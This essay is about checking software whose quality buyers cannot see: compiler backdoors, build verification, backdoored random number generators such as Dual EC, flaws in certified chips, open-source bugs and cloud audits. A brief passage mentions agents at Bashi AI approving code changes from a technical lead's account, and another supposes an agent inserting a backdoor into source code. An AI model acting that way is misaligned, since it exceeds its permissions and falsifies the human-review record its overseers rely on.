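If an organisation uses a tampered compiler binary to build all its other software, including later versions of the compiler, its programs can contain a backdoor even when all its source code is clean. Reading the source therefore can't rule out a backdoor. Thompson adds that he could have carried out the attack through other programs that handle programs, or even through the code built into a processor. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that a build tool other than a compiler can spread such an attack through a complete operating system.

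Thompson's argument shows that one kind of evidence is insufficient, but leaves open whether another kind would be enough. His moral, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," is broader than the argument supports. The argument also gives no reason to think that any particular compiler has a backdoor.

It also does not show that such a backdoor would last. The tampered compiler has to detect when it is compiling itself, and Malka and colleagues point out that large changes to the compiler's source could stop the backdoor from spreading without exposing it. They add that few implementations have been documented, so nobody knows how long one would last in practice.

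Thompson's own version eventually failed. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* quotes him as saying in 2021 that a bug made the compiler one byte longer every time someone recompiled it. The victims noticed the growth, which a more careful attacker would have avoided, and played with the compiler until they broke the part that reproduced itself. Thompson wasn't sure that they ever understood what they had found. This account is probably better evidence than the older one repeated in Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, in which he tried it on real victims who never noticed.

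### Attacks on build tools in practice

The largest known compromise of this general kind, XcodeGhost, was much cruder. Developers use Xcode to build apps for Apple devices. In 2015, security firms found that someone had been circulating a counterfeit copy that added malicious code to the apps it built, even though the apps' own source code was clean. Many developers in China had downloaded it from local file-sharing sites because downloads from Apple's servers were slow there.

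The infected apps, which included WeChat and Angry Birds 2, got into Apple's App Store even though Apple inspects apps before selling them. Early press reports put the number of infected apps in the hundreds. Wheeler notes that the security firm FireEye estimated more than 4,000. According to internal Apple emails disclosed in a 2021 court case, there were about 2,500, and 128 million people had downloaded at least one.

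XcodeGhost differed from Thompson's attack in that the counterfeit did not pass itself on to new copies of Xcode, and a developer could get rid of it by installing the real Xcode and rebuilding the app. Checking that the download carried Apple's digital signature would have prevented the attack, but people skipped this check even though it took little effort. A developer who used the fast download saved perhaps a few hours and bore little of the harm, because the malicious code ran on other people's phones.

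Other attackers have also tampered with programming tools. In 2009 a virus spread by infecting installations of the Delphi compiler, which then put the virus into every program they compiled. In an operation that the security company Kaspersky disclosed in 2019, attackers changed one line in the programming tools of at least three games companies, whose products then included a malicious library. No attacker is known to have used a self-reproducing compiler backdoor on a large scale. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a good one would be hard to find, but it suggests that attackers have had easier options.

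### Checking one compiler with another

The first official response was to guard compilers rather than verify them. According to Karger and Schell, their warning led the US government to require suppliers seeking its highest security rating to build new versions with a compiler kept under strict control. This makes tampering harder, but it doesn't let a buyer check whether tampering has already happened.

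A way of finding out came in 2005, when David A. Wheeler published a method called diverse double-compiling. The engineer Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a few sentences and then forgotten about it. The method compares the suspect compiler with the product of a different one. In the simplest case, where the supplier claims to have built the compiler with itself, it works like this:

1. Take the suspect compiler's source and compile it with a second, unrelated compiler. Call the result stage 1.
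2. Use stage 1 to compile the same source again. Call the result stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with the suspect binary, bit by bit.

Two compilers almost never turn the same source into the same instructions, so stage 1 will differ from the suspect binary. But stage 1 was built from the suspect compiler's source, so it should behave as that source specifies. When it compiles that source, it should produce the same binary as an untampered copy of the suspect compiler would.

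Suppose an honest version of the suspect compiler is 50,000 bytes long, and a backdoor adds 400 bytes. The second compiler produces longer programs.

| | Suspect is honest | Suspect has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect binary** | 50,000 bytes | 50,400 bytes |
| **Suspect compiles its own source** | 50,000 bytes, identical to the suspect | 50,400 bytes, identical to the suspect |
| **Stage 1: second compiler compiles that source** | 80,000 bytes | 80,000 bytes |
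| **Stage 2: stage 1 compiles that source** | 50,000 bytes | 50,000 bytes |
| **Stage 2 compared with the suspect** | Identical | Different |

Rebuilding a tampered compiler with itself does not expose the backdoor, because the compiler reproduces it exactly. The backdoor shows up only when a different compiler is used in the rebuild and the results are compared. A cleverer attacker might keep the tampered compiler's length at 50,000 bytes, so the test compares every bit rather than the size.

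The test assumes that the source is available and that the second compiler can compile it correctly. It also assumes that the suspect compiler, as its source describes it, always produces the same output from the same input. A compiler that stamps the date on its output, for example, can fail the test even if nobody has tampered with it. Finally, the test assumes that nothing in the second compiler or the computer running the test interferes with the result.

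That last condition is much easier to meet than it looks. The second compiler can be slow, and it can even contain a backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't affect this particular source. To fool the test, an attacker would have to plant matching backdoors in both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. It could be an old compiler from a rival company, or one the defender wrote for the purpose. Repeating the test with more compilers makes the attacker's task even harder.

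Passing the test shows that the binary matches its source. Someone still has to read the source, and a backdoor there can be well hidden, like the one an attacker slipped into the compression software XZ Utils, found in 2024. Wheeler gives a milder example from 2016, when users found that a Microsoft compiler was quietly adding code to their programs to send usage data. A match between source and binary wouldn't have revealed that. But the test does replace the almost hopeless job of reading the binary with reading source code, which programmers do every day.

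Wheeler demonstrated the check on a small C compiler in 2005. In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, he gave a formal proof, caught a deliberately corrupted compiler in a test, and successfully ran the check on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. The 2005 demonstration came 31 years after Karger and Schell's warning and needed no technology that Thompson lacked in 1983. Nobody seems to have had a reason to pay for it sooner. On a GCC mailing list in 2004, one contributor knew of no effort to make such a check, and another replied, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it."

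The technique has rarely been used since then. Wheeler's page, which refers to work as recent as January 2026, lists only one public application besides his own, to a small compiler called GNU Mes. Its developers rebuilt Mes on three operating systems with three versions of GCC and got identical results each time. Wheeler thinks these runs increase confidence only to a limited extent, because the three versions of GCC have much in common. The developers later did the same with an unrelated compiler.

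### Rebuilding from source, and from almost nothing

Reproducible builds have spread much further. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. Users who can't compile a program themselves can then rely on several independent parties who compile it and publish whether their results match the supplier's. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as the file storing the time of compilation. Members of the Debian operating system's community launched the Reproducible Builds project in 2015, according to *Lila* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring such builds.

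An independent rebuild can reveal tampering between a product's source and its release. Attackers of SolarWinds, a maker of network software, inserted a backdoor into its product during compilation. Outsiders couldn't have rebuilt that product because its source was private, but the company or an auditor could have.

As of 2026, several versions of Linux routinely test whether their packages are reproducible. Malka and two colleagues rebuilt old versions of the package collection behind one of them, NixOS, and found that 69% to 91% of packages came out identical. The share trended upward from 2017 to 2023. Commercial software is well behind. The messaging company Telegram lets outsiders check its apps in this way, but in early 2021 it still called this experimental, and Apple's restrictions made the iPhone version especially hard to check.

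Reproducible builds alone don't stop Thompson's attack, as *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) points out. If every verifier uses the same tampered compiler, they all get the same tampered binary and report a match.

Another approach is to start from as little compiled code as possible. Building an operating system from source requires a compiler, and somebody has to supply that compiler as a binary. In a bootstrappable build, a tiny program builds a slightly larger one, which builds a simple compiler, and so on up to a modern one. If the starting program, or seed, is small enough, people can inspect it themselves. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, another version of Linux, reduced the seed for their compilers to 357 bytes, though they still needed a ready-made interpreter to run the build steps. Few others have gone so far. NixOS still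 starts from about twenty prebuilt programs, including a C compiler, according to Malka and colleagues.

None of these methods verifies the processor that everything runs on. Comparing two chips is far harder than comparing two files, and chip designers often cannot see the details of components they license.

### Honest mistakes in compilers

Most compiler faults are accidents. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah published the best-known search for them in 2011. They built Csmith, which writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. It avoids programs that C gives no defined meaning, such as those that read past the end of a list. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran all the versions and compared the answers. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

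Over three years, a team testing compilers reported more than 325 bugs that the compilers' developers hadn't known about. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, its main open-source rival. GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to hold up a release. Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong instructions for others. One version of GCC, which came with the Ubuntu operating system, miscompiled a short function that checked whether 1 was greater than 255, so the function returned true.

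Years of everyday use by huge numbers of people had not revealed every bug in these compilers. However, random programs contain combinations that no person would write, and many of the bugs may never have harmed anyone.

Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, built the C compiler CompCert with a computer-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found errors in parts the proof did not cover, such as the code that first reads the C source. But after about six years of processor time, it had found none of the middle-stage errors that turned up in all the other compilers. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find an error that produced wrong instructions.

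That is strong evidence that the proof made CompCert more reliable. Leroy reported in 2009 that programs compiled with CompCert ran only about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC at a common optimisation setting. Backus had feared for FORTRAN's future if its programs took twice as long to run as hand-written ones, so a 12% slowdown looks small. Yet most of the industry still uses GCC and LLVM, and CompCert is used mainly in safety-critical work.

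Neither Csmith nor the proof protects against Thompson's attack. Csmith's random programs will almost never include the login program that triggers the backdoor. The proof covers only CompCert's source code, which somebody has to compile with another compiler.

### Whether AI coding tools are the next compiler

People who defend leaving AI-written code unread often compare it to compiler output. Programmers stopped reading machine instructions, so perhaps they will stop reading source code too, and be right to. FORTRAN's history gives this some support. The language had no official standard until 1966, nine years after its release, and its own designers couldn't always follow the compiler's output. IBM had even promised in its first report on the language that it would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Sceptics were right to doubt that promise, but those who refused to use the compiler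 were still mistaken.

However, the checks that later made compilers dependable need a definition of the right answer. The rules of C settle what most programs mean, so when two compilers produce programs that give different results, at least one compiler is usually wrong. A coding agent's instructions are often less precise. If a manager tells an agent to remove customers who haven't bought anything for a year, the manager hasn't said whether a returned purchase counts, or whether "remove" means hiding the customers from a list or deleting records that the tax authorities may ask for. Two good agents could write different but defensible programs. Comparing the programs, as in the Csmith study, would reveal the disagreement but not which agent was at fault.

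Agents also tend to produce different code each time, partly because a language model picks its words with some randomness and partly because suppliers keep replacing their models. This problem is easier to solve, because someone with a copy of the model can hold the random choices constant and control the hardware, so that the same request always gives the same code. Outsiders could then confirm which model wrote a program, much as they confirm a reproducible build, but they still wouldn't know whether the program did what the manager wanted.

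Compilers also have the advantage of being shared. If a bug in GCC affects one company, it probably affects others as well. They all report it to the same developers, who can add a test so that the bug doesn't come back. An agent writes a new program for each request, and a mistake in it may exist nowhere else, so only that program's users are likely to find it. Developers can share tests of the model, but a model that gets 99% of tasks right may still have got a particular program wrong.

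In one respect, AI-written code is easier to check than a compiler's output, because agents write source code, which people can read. If an agent wrote a backdoor, it would be in the source for a reviewer to find. Programmers who stopped reading machine instructions still read the source, but a company like StrongDM, which forbids human review of its agents' code, gives that up too and has only its tests to check the code.

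The comparison between coding agents and compilers works best when the user can define the right answer in advance. When an agent translates an existing program into another language, the old program supplies the correct result for any input, so engineers can compare the two versions on millions of inputs. Giving an agent a two- or three-sentence request is more like hiring a contractor, and a client who can't specify the job exactly would normally want to look at the work.

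## Closed cryptographic libraries: quality the buyer cannot see

Most companies that need encryption use a cryptographic library, which is ready-made code that encrypts data, signs documents and generates secret keys. Many of these libraries are closed, meaning the supplier keeps the source code private. A buyer can measure how fast a closed library runs and check that encrypted messages decrypt correctly. But encryption that a spy could break also passes both tests, because its output looks just as scrambled as that of secure encryption.

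### Goods whose quality buyers cannot judge

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) used the idea to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. Anderson's example has 100 good used cars, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons come up for sale. Once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000.

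If quality varies continuously, the market can vanish. In Akerlof's model, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer. At any price p in that range, owners sell only the cars that are worth p or less to them. The average car on sale is therefore worth p/2 to its owner and 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. Nobody will pay p for something worth 0.75p, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

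A software supplier in this position is more likely to stop paying to make its product good than to withdraw it. Suppose 100 suppliers have equal shares of a market, and a sound library is worth $2,000 more to a customer than an unsound one. If one supplier makes its library sound, the average value rises by $20, and so does the price that all 100 can charge. That supplier's customers get $2,000 more value per copy, but it can charge them only $20 more.

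Akerlof lists institutions that counter uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and disappointed customers can retaliate against a brand by buying elsewhere. But both depend on somebody noticing the failure. The buyer of an encryption library may never find out that it is flawed, whereas the buyer of a used car usually finds out within months whether it is a lemon.

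That makes the library a credence good. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast such goods with clothes, which buyers can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the category in 1973, with repair services as a typical example. A driver can tell that the car works again, but not whether it needed a new part.

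*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites evidence that experts exploit this ignorance. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. In the paper's own model, the market can keep experts honest under certain conditions, one of which is that either customers can verify what the expert did or the law makes the expert liable when a cheap repair fails to fix the problem.

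Buyers of closed libraries usually have neither protection. They can't see what the supplier did, and they would struggle to prove that it failed. A driver knows a repair didn't work if the car still makes a strange noise, but a company whose encryption has failed gets no such sign, because an eavesdropper can copy its messages without changing them.

### Shipping first and securing later

Anderson argues that suppliers would neglect security even if they knew how to provide it. Many software products become more useful as more people adopt them, and they cost a lot to develop but almost nothing to copy. Customers are also locked in when switching to another product costs more than putting up with the faults of their current one. These conditions tend to produce one dominant firm, so a supplier gains more from reaching the market early than from releasing a sound product. Anderson sums up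 the policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and calls it perfectly rational in many such markets.

Security can make a new product less attractive. A new operating system needs other companies to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson uses this to explain why Windows 95 had little security, which helped Microsoft attract developers but left users to bear the costs of support.

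Cash machines provide some evidence that it matters who pays for a failure. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security. This is weak evidence because the four countries differ in other ways, but it is what one would expect if firms neglect checks when they bear only a small share of the losses.

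The argument about early arrival fits operating systems better than encryption libraries, which gain much less from having many users. Lock-in does apply to libraries, because a manufacturer that has built one into its products must rewrite and retest those products before it can switch to another.

### When the seller doesn't know either

In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Grigg (2008) argues that when buyers can't judge a product, sellers may not be able to either. The owner of a burglar alarm, for example, can check that it beeps, but neither the owner nor the manufacturer can easily check that it reduces burglaries. Hiring a burglar would test it against only that burglar, and others would look for gaps that one missed. Grigg calls a product a silver bullet if people sell it as effective without any rational means of backing up the claim.

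Grigg thinks buyers of silver bullets choose mainly to avoid blame. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of a break-in, and the bad publicity from a break-in would cost it an extra $50,000 if it lacked a product that all its rivals had. Buying the product saves the firm an expected $5,000, even if the product does nothing to stop break-ins, so the firm buys it at a price of $3,000. Once everyone owns the same set of products, the industry calls the set best practice, and a firm that tries something better risks standing out if that fails.

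Grigg supports this with anecdotes and knows of no study that tests whether sellers are better informed than buyers. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), which restates the disagreement with Anderson, cites a survey commissioned by Microsoft and RSA. Nearly all the companies surveyed rated their security controls as equally effective, regardless of how much they spent or how many incidents they had. This is good evidence that buyers don't know how well their controls work, but it doesn't establish what sellers know.

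The three models suit different faults, and the same library can have all of them:

| Model | Does the supplier know? | Does the buyer learn from use? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lemon** | Yes | Yes, after paying | A library that crashes under heavy load |
| **Credence good** | Yes | No | A library that its supplier has secretly weakened |
| **Silver bullet** | No | No | A library with a flaw that nobody has found |

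The distinction affects which remedies can work. A supplier's reputation suffers if its library crashes, and the threat of a lawsuit may persuade it to reveal a weakness it knows about. Neither reputation nor the threat of a lawsuit can make a supplier reveal a flaw it hasn't found, although a large enough penalty might make it search harder. Some AI models belong in the last row too, since their developers can't fully explain their behaviour.

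### A random number generator with a hidden key

Secret keys come from random numbers. A computer collects a little physical randomness, and a pseudorandom number generator stretches it into as many numbers as programs need. The generator has an internal state, which it updates by a fixed rule. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later number, including future keys. Since computers send some of these numbers openly, a safe generator must make it impossible to work out its state from its output.

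Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that uses two constants, P and Q, linked by a hidden number. Someone who picks the constants independently never learns that number, and nobody knows a practical way to calculate it. But someone who chooses the number first and uses it to derive one constant from the other can later work out the generator's next state from a small sample of output. The constants look the same in both cases. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) compare the hidden number to a skeleton key. They write that an honest designer would have thrown the key away, but that the generator should never have had one.

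The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects government communications and spies on foreign ones, supplied the generator and its constants. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was then preparing a standard for random number generators. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied that they could have generated Q in a way that made it much harder for anyone to know the hidden number, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and forbidden him to discuss it publicly. Ten years later, Kelsey said he hadn't seen at the time why this mattered.

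In 2006 outside cryptographers showed that Dual EC's output was measurably biased, a basic defect in a random number generator. The generator was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives. NIST still included it in the standard that June. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, told a large cryptography conference that whoever had chosen the constants might be able to predict the output. The security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the hidden number that would make this possible, and kept the generator in its standard.

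Users could in theory have protected themselves by generating their own constants. An appendix to the standard explained how, but the standard advised against it. To pass FIPS validation, the laboratory testing that many products need before the US government will buy them, a product had to use the constants the NSA had supplied. A supplier that kept the generator but replaced the constants to remove the suspected backdoor would therefore have lost its certificate.

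Dozens of commercial libraries offered Dual EC, although academic cryptographers had assumed after 2007 that nobody would use it. BSAFE, a toolkit that RSA Security licensed to other technology firms, used it by default. RSA hadn't exactly hidden this, but the choice was so odd that no cryptographer had noticed, according to Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of "Extended Random"*. In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which strongly suggested that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then withdrew its recommendation. RSA stopped shipping Dual EC as the default only after that, according to CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy.

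That December, Reuters reported in a story carried by the Lincoln Daily News that RSA had received $10 million under a deal that made Dual EC the default, more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. Former employees said that business managers had handled the deal, and several believed that officials had misled the company by presenting Dual EC as an advance in security. RSA "categorically" denied making a secret contract to adopt a generator that it knew to be flawed. In the same statement, which Schneier quotes in *NSA Spying*, RSA said it chose the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption. Neither claim contradicts the reported payment.

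Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a more innocent account in 2014. He said the agency wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and expected that nobody else would use it because it was too slow and ugly. That is hard to reconcile with a payment to make Dual EC the default in a product for other companies.

If RSA's account is true, the company was itself a buyer in 2004, as unable as its customers to judge the quality of the product, and the party that could judge it was one step further up the supply chain. After August 2007, RSA had a specific public warning and faster alternatives. Microsoft and Cisco also included Dual EC in products but made other generators the default, so a firm that wanted to act on the warning could do so.

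### The Juniper break-in

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen firewalls, devices that control and encrypt traffic between a company's network and the internet. Its customers included major banks and the US Department of Defense. In October 2008, more than a year after Shumow and Ferguson's warning, Juniper added Dual EC to the devices' operating system, ScreenOS.

Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) gives a commercial explanation for Juniper's use of Dual EC, a random number generator. According to a former US intelligence official and three Juniper employees, the Pentagon tied some future contracts to the generator's use. Juniper's engineers knew of the suspected backdoor and some were worried, but NIST had approved the generator and the company wanted to please a large customer. The Pentagon declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

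Juniper said in 2013 that its customers were protected because it had replaced the NSA's Q with its own and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator before using it. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered dozens of versions of ScreenOS and found that neither safeguard worked. Because of a programming error, the second generator never ran in the default configuration, so the devices released Dual EC's raw output. An intruder had also replaced Juniper's Q with another in 2012, the year before Juniper's statement, and so had presumably gained the ability to decrypt customers' traffic.

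The intruder needed to change very little. ScreenOS tested its generator by comparing a sample of the output with a stored answer, so the intruder changed that answer too. The new output looked as random as the old to anyone without the hidden number, so testing it could not have revealed the swap.

Juniper discovered the change in an internal code review and announced it in December 2015, more than three years after it was made. Bloomberg, citing two people involved in the company's investigation and an internal document, attributes the intrusion to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposes all cyberattacks and objected to attribution without conclusive evidence. Juniper told customers that they could not tell whether anyone had read their traffic. Its first repair restored its own Q, and it agreed to remove Dual EC only after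 outside researchers had published their findings.

An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS as using the second generator, which never ran. Green, in *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*, adds that the public certification documents don't mention Dual EC. A customer who read them carefully would have misunderstood how the product worked.

### Certified chips with undiscovered flaws

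The German chipmaker Infineon supplies security chips for identity cards, passports and computers, along with a closed cryptographic library that runs on them. Its products have passed FIPS testing and evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a laboratory paid by the manufacturer examines a product against written security claims. Researchers have since found two serious flaws in the library, though nobody has suggested that Infineon introduced either deliberately.

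The first, known as ROCA, affected RSA encryption. An RSA key is the product of two large prime numbers, and it is secure only if nobody can work out which two. To save time, Infineon's library chose primes with a particular mathematical structure, which left so few possibilities that an attacker could search them using only the public half of a key. For 2,048-bit keys, a common size, the search would take at most about 100 years on one processor core, but an attacker could rent thousands of cores and finish much sooner.

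A team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced the ROCA flaw in October 2017. The faulty code had gone unnoticed since 2012 or earlier, in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and under Common Criteria at EAL5+, a fairly demanding level. The team estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. These included about 750,000 identity cards in Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people who use the cards to sign contracts and vote online. In November the Estonian government suspended the cards' certificates until holders updated them. It knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

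FIPS testing checks, among other things, that a product's algorithms give correct results, and Infineon's did. Its primes were real primes, and the keys encrypted and decrypted properly. The Common Criteria evaluation examined the product in more depth. Infineon said that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had certified the function that generated the primes, and that nobody had discovered a mathematical weakness during certification. The detailed evaluation reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly the evaluators looked for one. The Czech team found the pattern without seeing the source code, by generating and studying large numbers of keys, which any laboratory could have done.

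Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab disclosed the second flaw, EUCLEAK, in September 2024. The mathematics was sound, but the chip leaked information as it worked. One step in making a digital signature took slightly longer for some secret values than for others, and Roche could measure the difference from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. An attacker would need the device in hand, considerable skill and roughly €10,000 of equipment, so most owners were in little danger. The flaw affected every YubiKey 5 (a small device for logging in securely) running software older than version 5.7. It probably affected many other products with Infineon chips, though nobody has published a reliable count.

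According to NinjaLab, the EUCLEAK vulnerability went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Evaluations at those levels are supposed to include attacks of this kind. If each evaluation had independently had a 10% chance of finding the flaw, all 80 would have missed it with probability 0.9^80, or about 0.02%. With a 1% chance each, that probability is about 45%. So either each evaluation was very unlikely to find the flaw, or the evaluations weren't independent. The second is at least partly true, because the scheme lets an evaluator of a finished card rely on the existing certificate for the chip inside.

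Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote in 2007 that some evaluation schemes were so badly managed that approved products were less secure than random ones (quoted in TaoSecurity, *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*, 2007). ROCA and EUCLEAK don't show that this was true of Infineon's chips, since nobody has compared them with uncertified ones, and the evaluations may have caught other flaws before release. But a buyer who took the certificates as evidence that the library had no serious weakness was wrong for years. Anderson also points out that a certificate can hurt a customer in court, because a judge may be less willing to order a supplier to hand over its technical documents if the product has passed an official evaluation.

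### Whether open code solves the problem

Insisting on open-source libraries, whose code anyone may read, would not rule out serious bugs. OpenSSL, the best known, encrypts connections to a large share of the world's websites. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a bug later named Heartbleed. One feature let a computer have a server repeat a short message to check that the connection was still alive. The server did not check the message's stated length, so a sender who overstated it also received whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys.

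One of OpenSSL's few developers reviewed the change that introduced the Heartbleed bug before accepting it. The bug then remained in the public source code for two years, until April 2014, when about half a million websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable. Some of these sites belonged to the richest companies in the world, any of which could have paid someone to read the code. The OpenSSL project was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. A company that paid for an inspection would have borne the whole cost and shared the benefit with its competitors.

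OpenSSL had also included Dual EC at a sponsor's request, though not as the default. Bernstein and colleagues report that the certified version of OpenSSL failed its self-test and didn't run whenever a user selected Dual EC. Although the code was public and a laboratory had approved it, probably nobody had ever tried to use it.

Even a well-funded defender can miss a bug that an attacker finds. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with the source code and 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of finding the attacker's bug among them. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but the example's figures imply the lower numbers.) The defender's odds improve if one repair removes thousands of bugs at once,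 or if the part that matters for security is small enough to search completely.

Openness also gives attackers a way in. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on XZ Utils, which most versions of Linux include. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful changes. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Tan eventually gained the authority to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one with a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard way to log in to a computer remotely.

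Reading the project's public code would not have been enough to catch this. Tan had hidden the harmful instructions in files that looked like test data, and the line that activated them appeared only in the packaged release, not in the public record of changes. A reproducible build from that package would not have exposed the problem either, because its output would have matched the distributed binary.

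Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the first infected release. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not the stable versions that most organisations run, though it might well have reached those too if it had slowed logins slightly less.

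Freund noticed the symptom through luck and persistence, and could have noticed it in a closed program too. Openness helped afterwards, because he could follow the problem into another project's files without asking permission. Other engineers confirmed his report within hours and could then search years of Tan's contributions for anything else suspicious. Openness also helped with Heartbleed. Neel Mehta of Google found it by reading OpenSSL line by line, although the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently with a testing tool.

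| Flaw | Code | Time before disclosure | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Juniper's altered constant** | Closed | Over 3 years | The supplier reviewed its own code |
| **ROCA** | Closed | At least 5 years | Outsiders studied the keys |
| **EUCLEAK** | Closed | 14 years | An outsider measured a device |
| **Heartbleed** | Open | 2 years | Outsiders read the code and tested it |
| **XZ Utils** | Open | 5 weeks | An outsider investigated a delay |

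The open-source flaws came to light sooner, but five famous cases can't show that this is typical. Shellshock, a serious bug in the open-source program Bash, went unnoticed for about 25 years before someone reported it in 2014. Dual EC is a mixed case because its design was public but the products that used it were closed. The public design let Shumow and Ferguson warn about it within about a year of the standard's release, but customers of the closed products had no easy way to learn that the warning applied to them.

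Open code therefore removes one obstacle to verification, the supplier's refusal of access, but someone still has to pay for the work. After Heartbleed, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other large companies pledged several million dollars to support OpenSSL and similar projects. They could have done so at any time in the previous two years. A determined customer can examine even closed software to some extent if they have a copy. Researchers began taking Juniper's software apart within days of the company's announcement because the software was already running on devices that anyone could buy.

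## Cloud services: checking left to paid auditors

Cloud software runs on the supplier's machines and customers use it over the internet, so they have no copy to take apart. They can't read the code or compare the program with a rebuilt one, and they usually can't find out which of the supplier's employees and contractors can reach their data. The supplier also decides when the software changes. A company that runs its own mail server can try an update on a spare machine and put it off if something breaks. A cloud supplier may change its service several times a day without asking customers, and a customer who has run 3,000 tests without a failure on one version still has no bound on the failure rate of the next.

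In return, customers get a supplier that can fix a fault for everyone at once and afford security staff that a small firm could not. Most organisations also access the leading AI models through cloud services.

### What customers get instead of inspection

Customers rely partly on contracts, in which the supplier promises to protect their data. But these contracts commonly cap what the supplier must pay at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a customer that pays $50,000 a year and loses $5 million in a leak would recover at most 1% of its loss, and only if it found out about the leak.

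The usual evidence that a supplier keeps its promises is a SOC 2 report, which follows rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The supplier hires and pays an accounting firm to do the audit. The supplier describes its own system and lists its controls, such as a rule that someone other than the author approves each code change. The auditor tests those controls, reports the results and gives an overall opinion. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

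Auditors generally test a sample. Suppose 5% of a supplier's code changes broke the approval rule and the auditor looked at 25 changes. The chance that all 25 were in order is 0.95^25, or about 28%. Even checking every change would show only that a person had approved each one, not that the changes were safe. At Bashi AI, where agents approved changes from the technical lead's account, the record didn't reliably show even that a person had approved them. Preparing for an honest audit can still help, for instance by making a company close the accounts of people who left long ago.

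Accounting firms in the AICPA's programme must have their practice reviewed by another firm, but only once every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, a blog post by the vendor Lema, points out that a new firm can therefore sell audits before anyone has reviewed its work.

The US government has a more demanding scheme. In 2011 the Obama administration told agencies to use cloud services where these were secure, reliable and cost-effective, and created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that each agency wouldn't have to repeat the same review. The supplier hires and pays an accredited assessor. An agency that wants the product can then evaluate it, and FedRAMP's taxpayer-funded staff review the result.

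### The GCC High review

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. After an assessor hired by Microsoft examined it, the Justice Department approved it in early 2020 and soon began using it. FedRAMP received the application that April. In 2026 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reconstructed what happened next from internal memos, emails and minutes, and from interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

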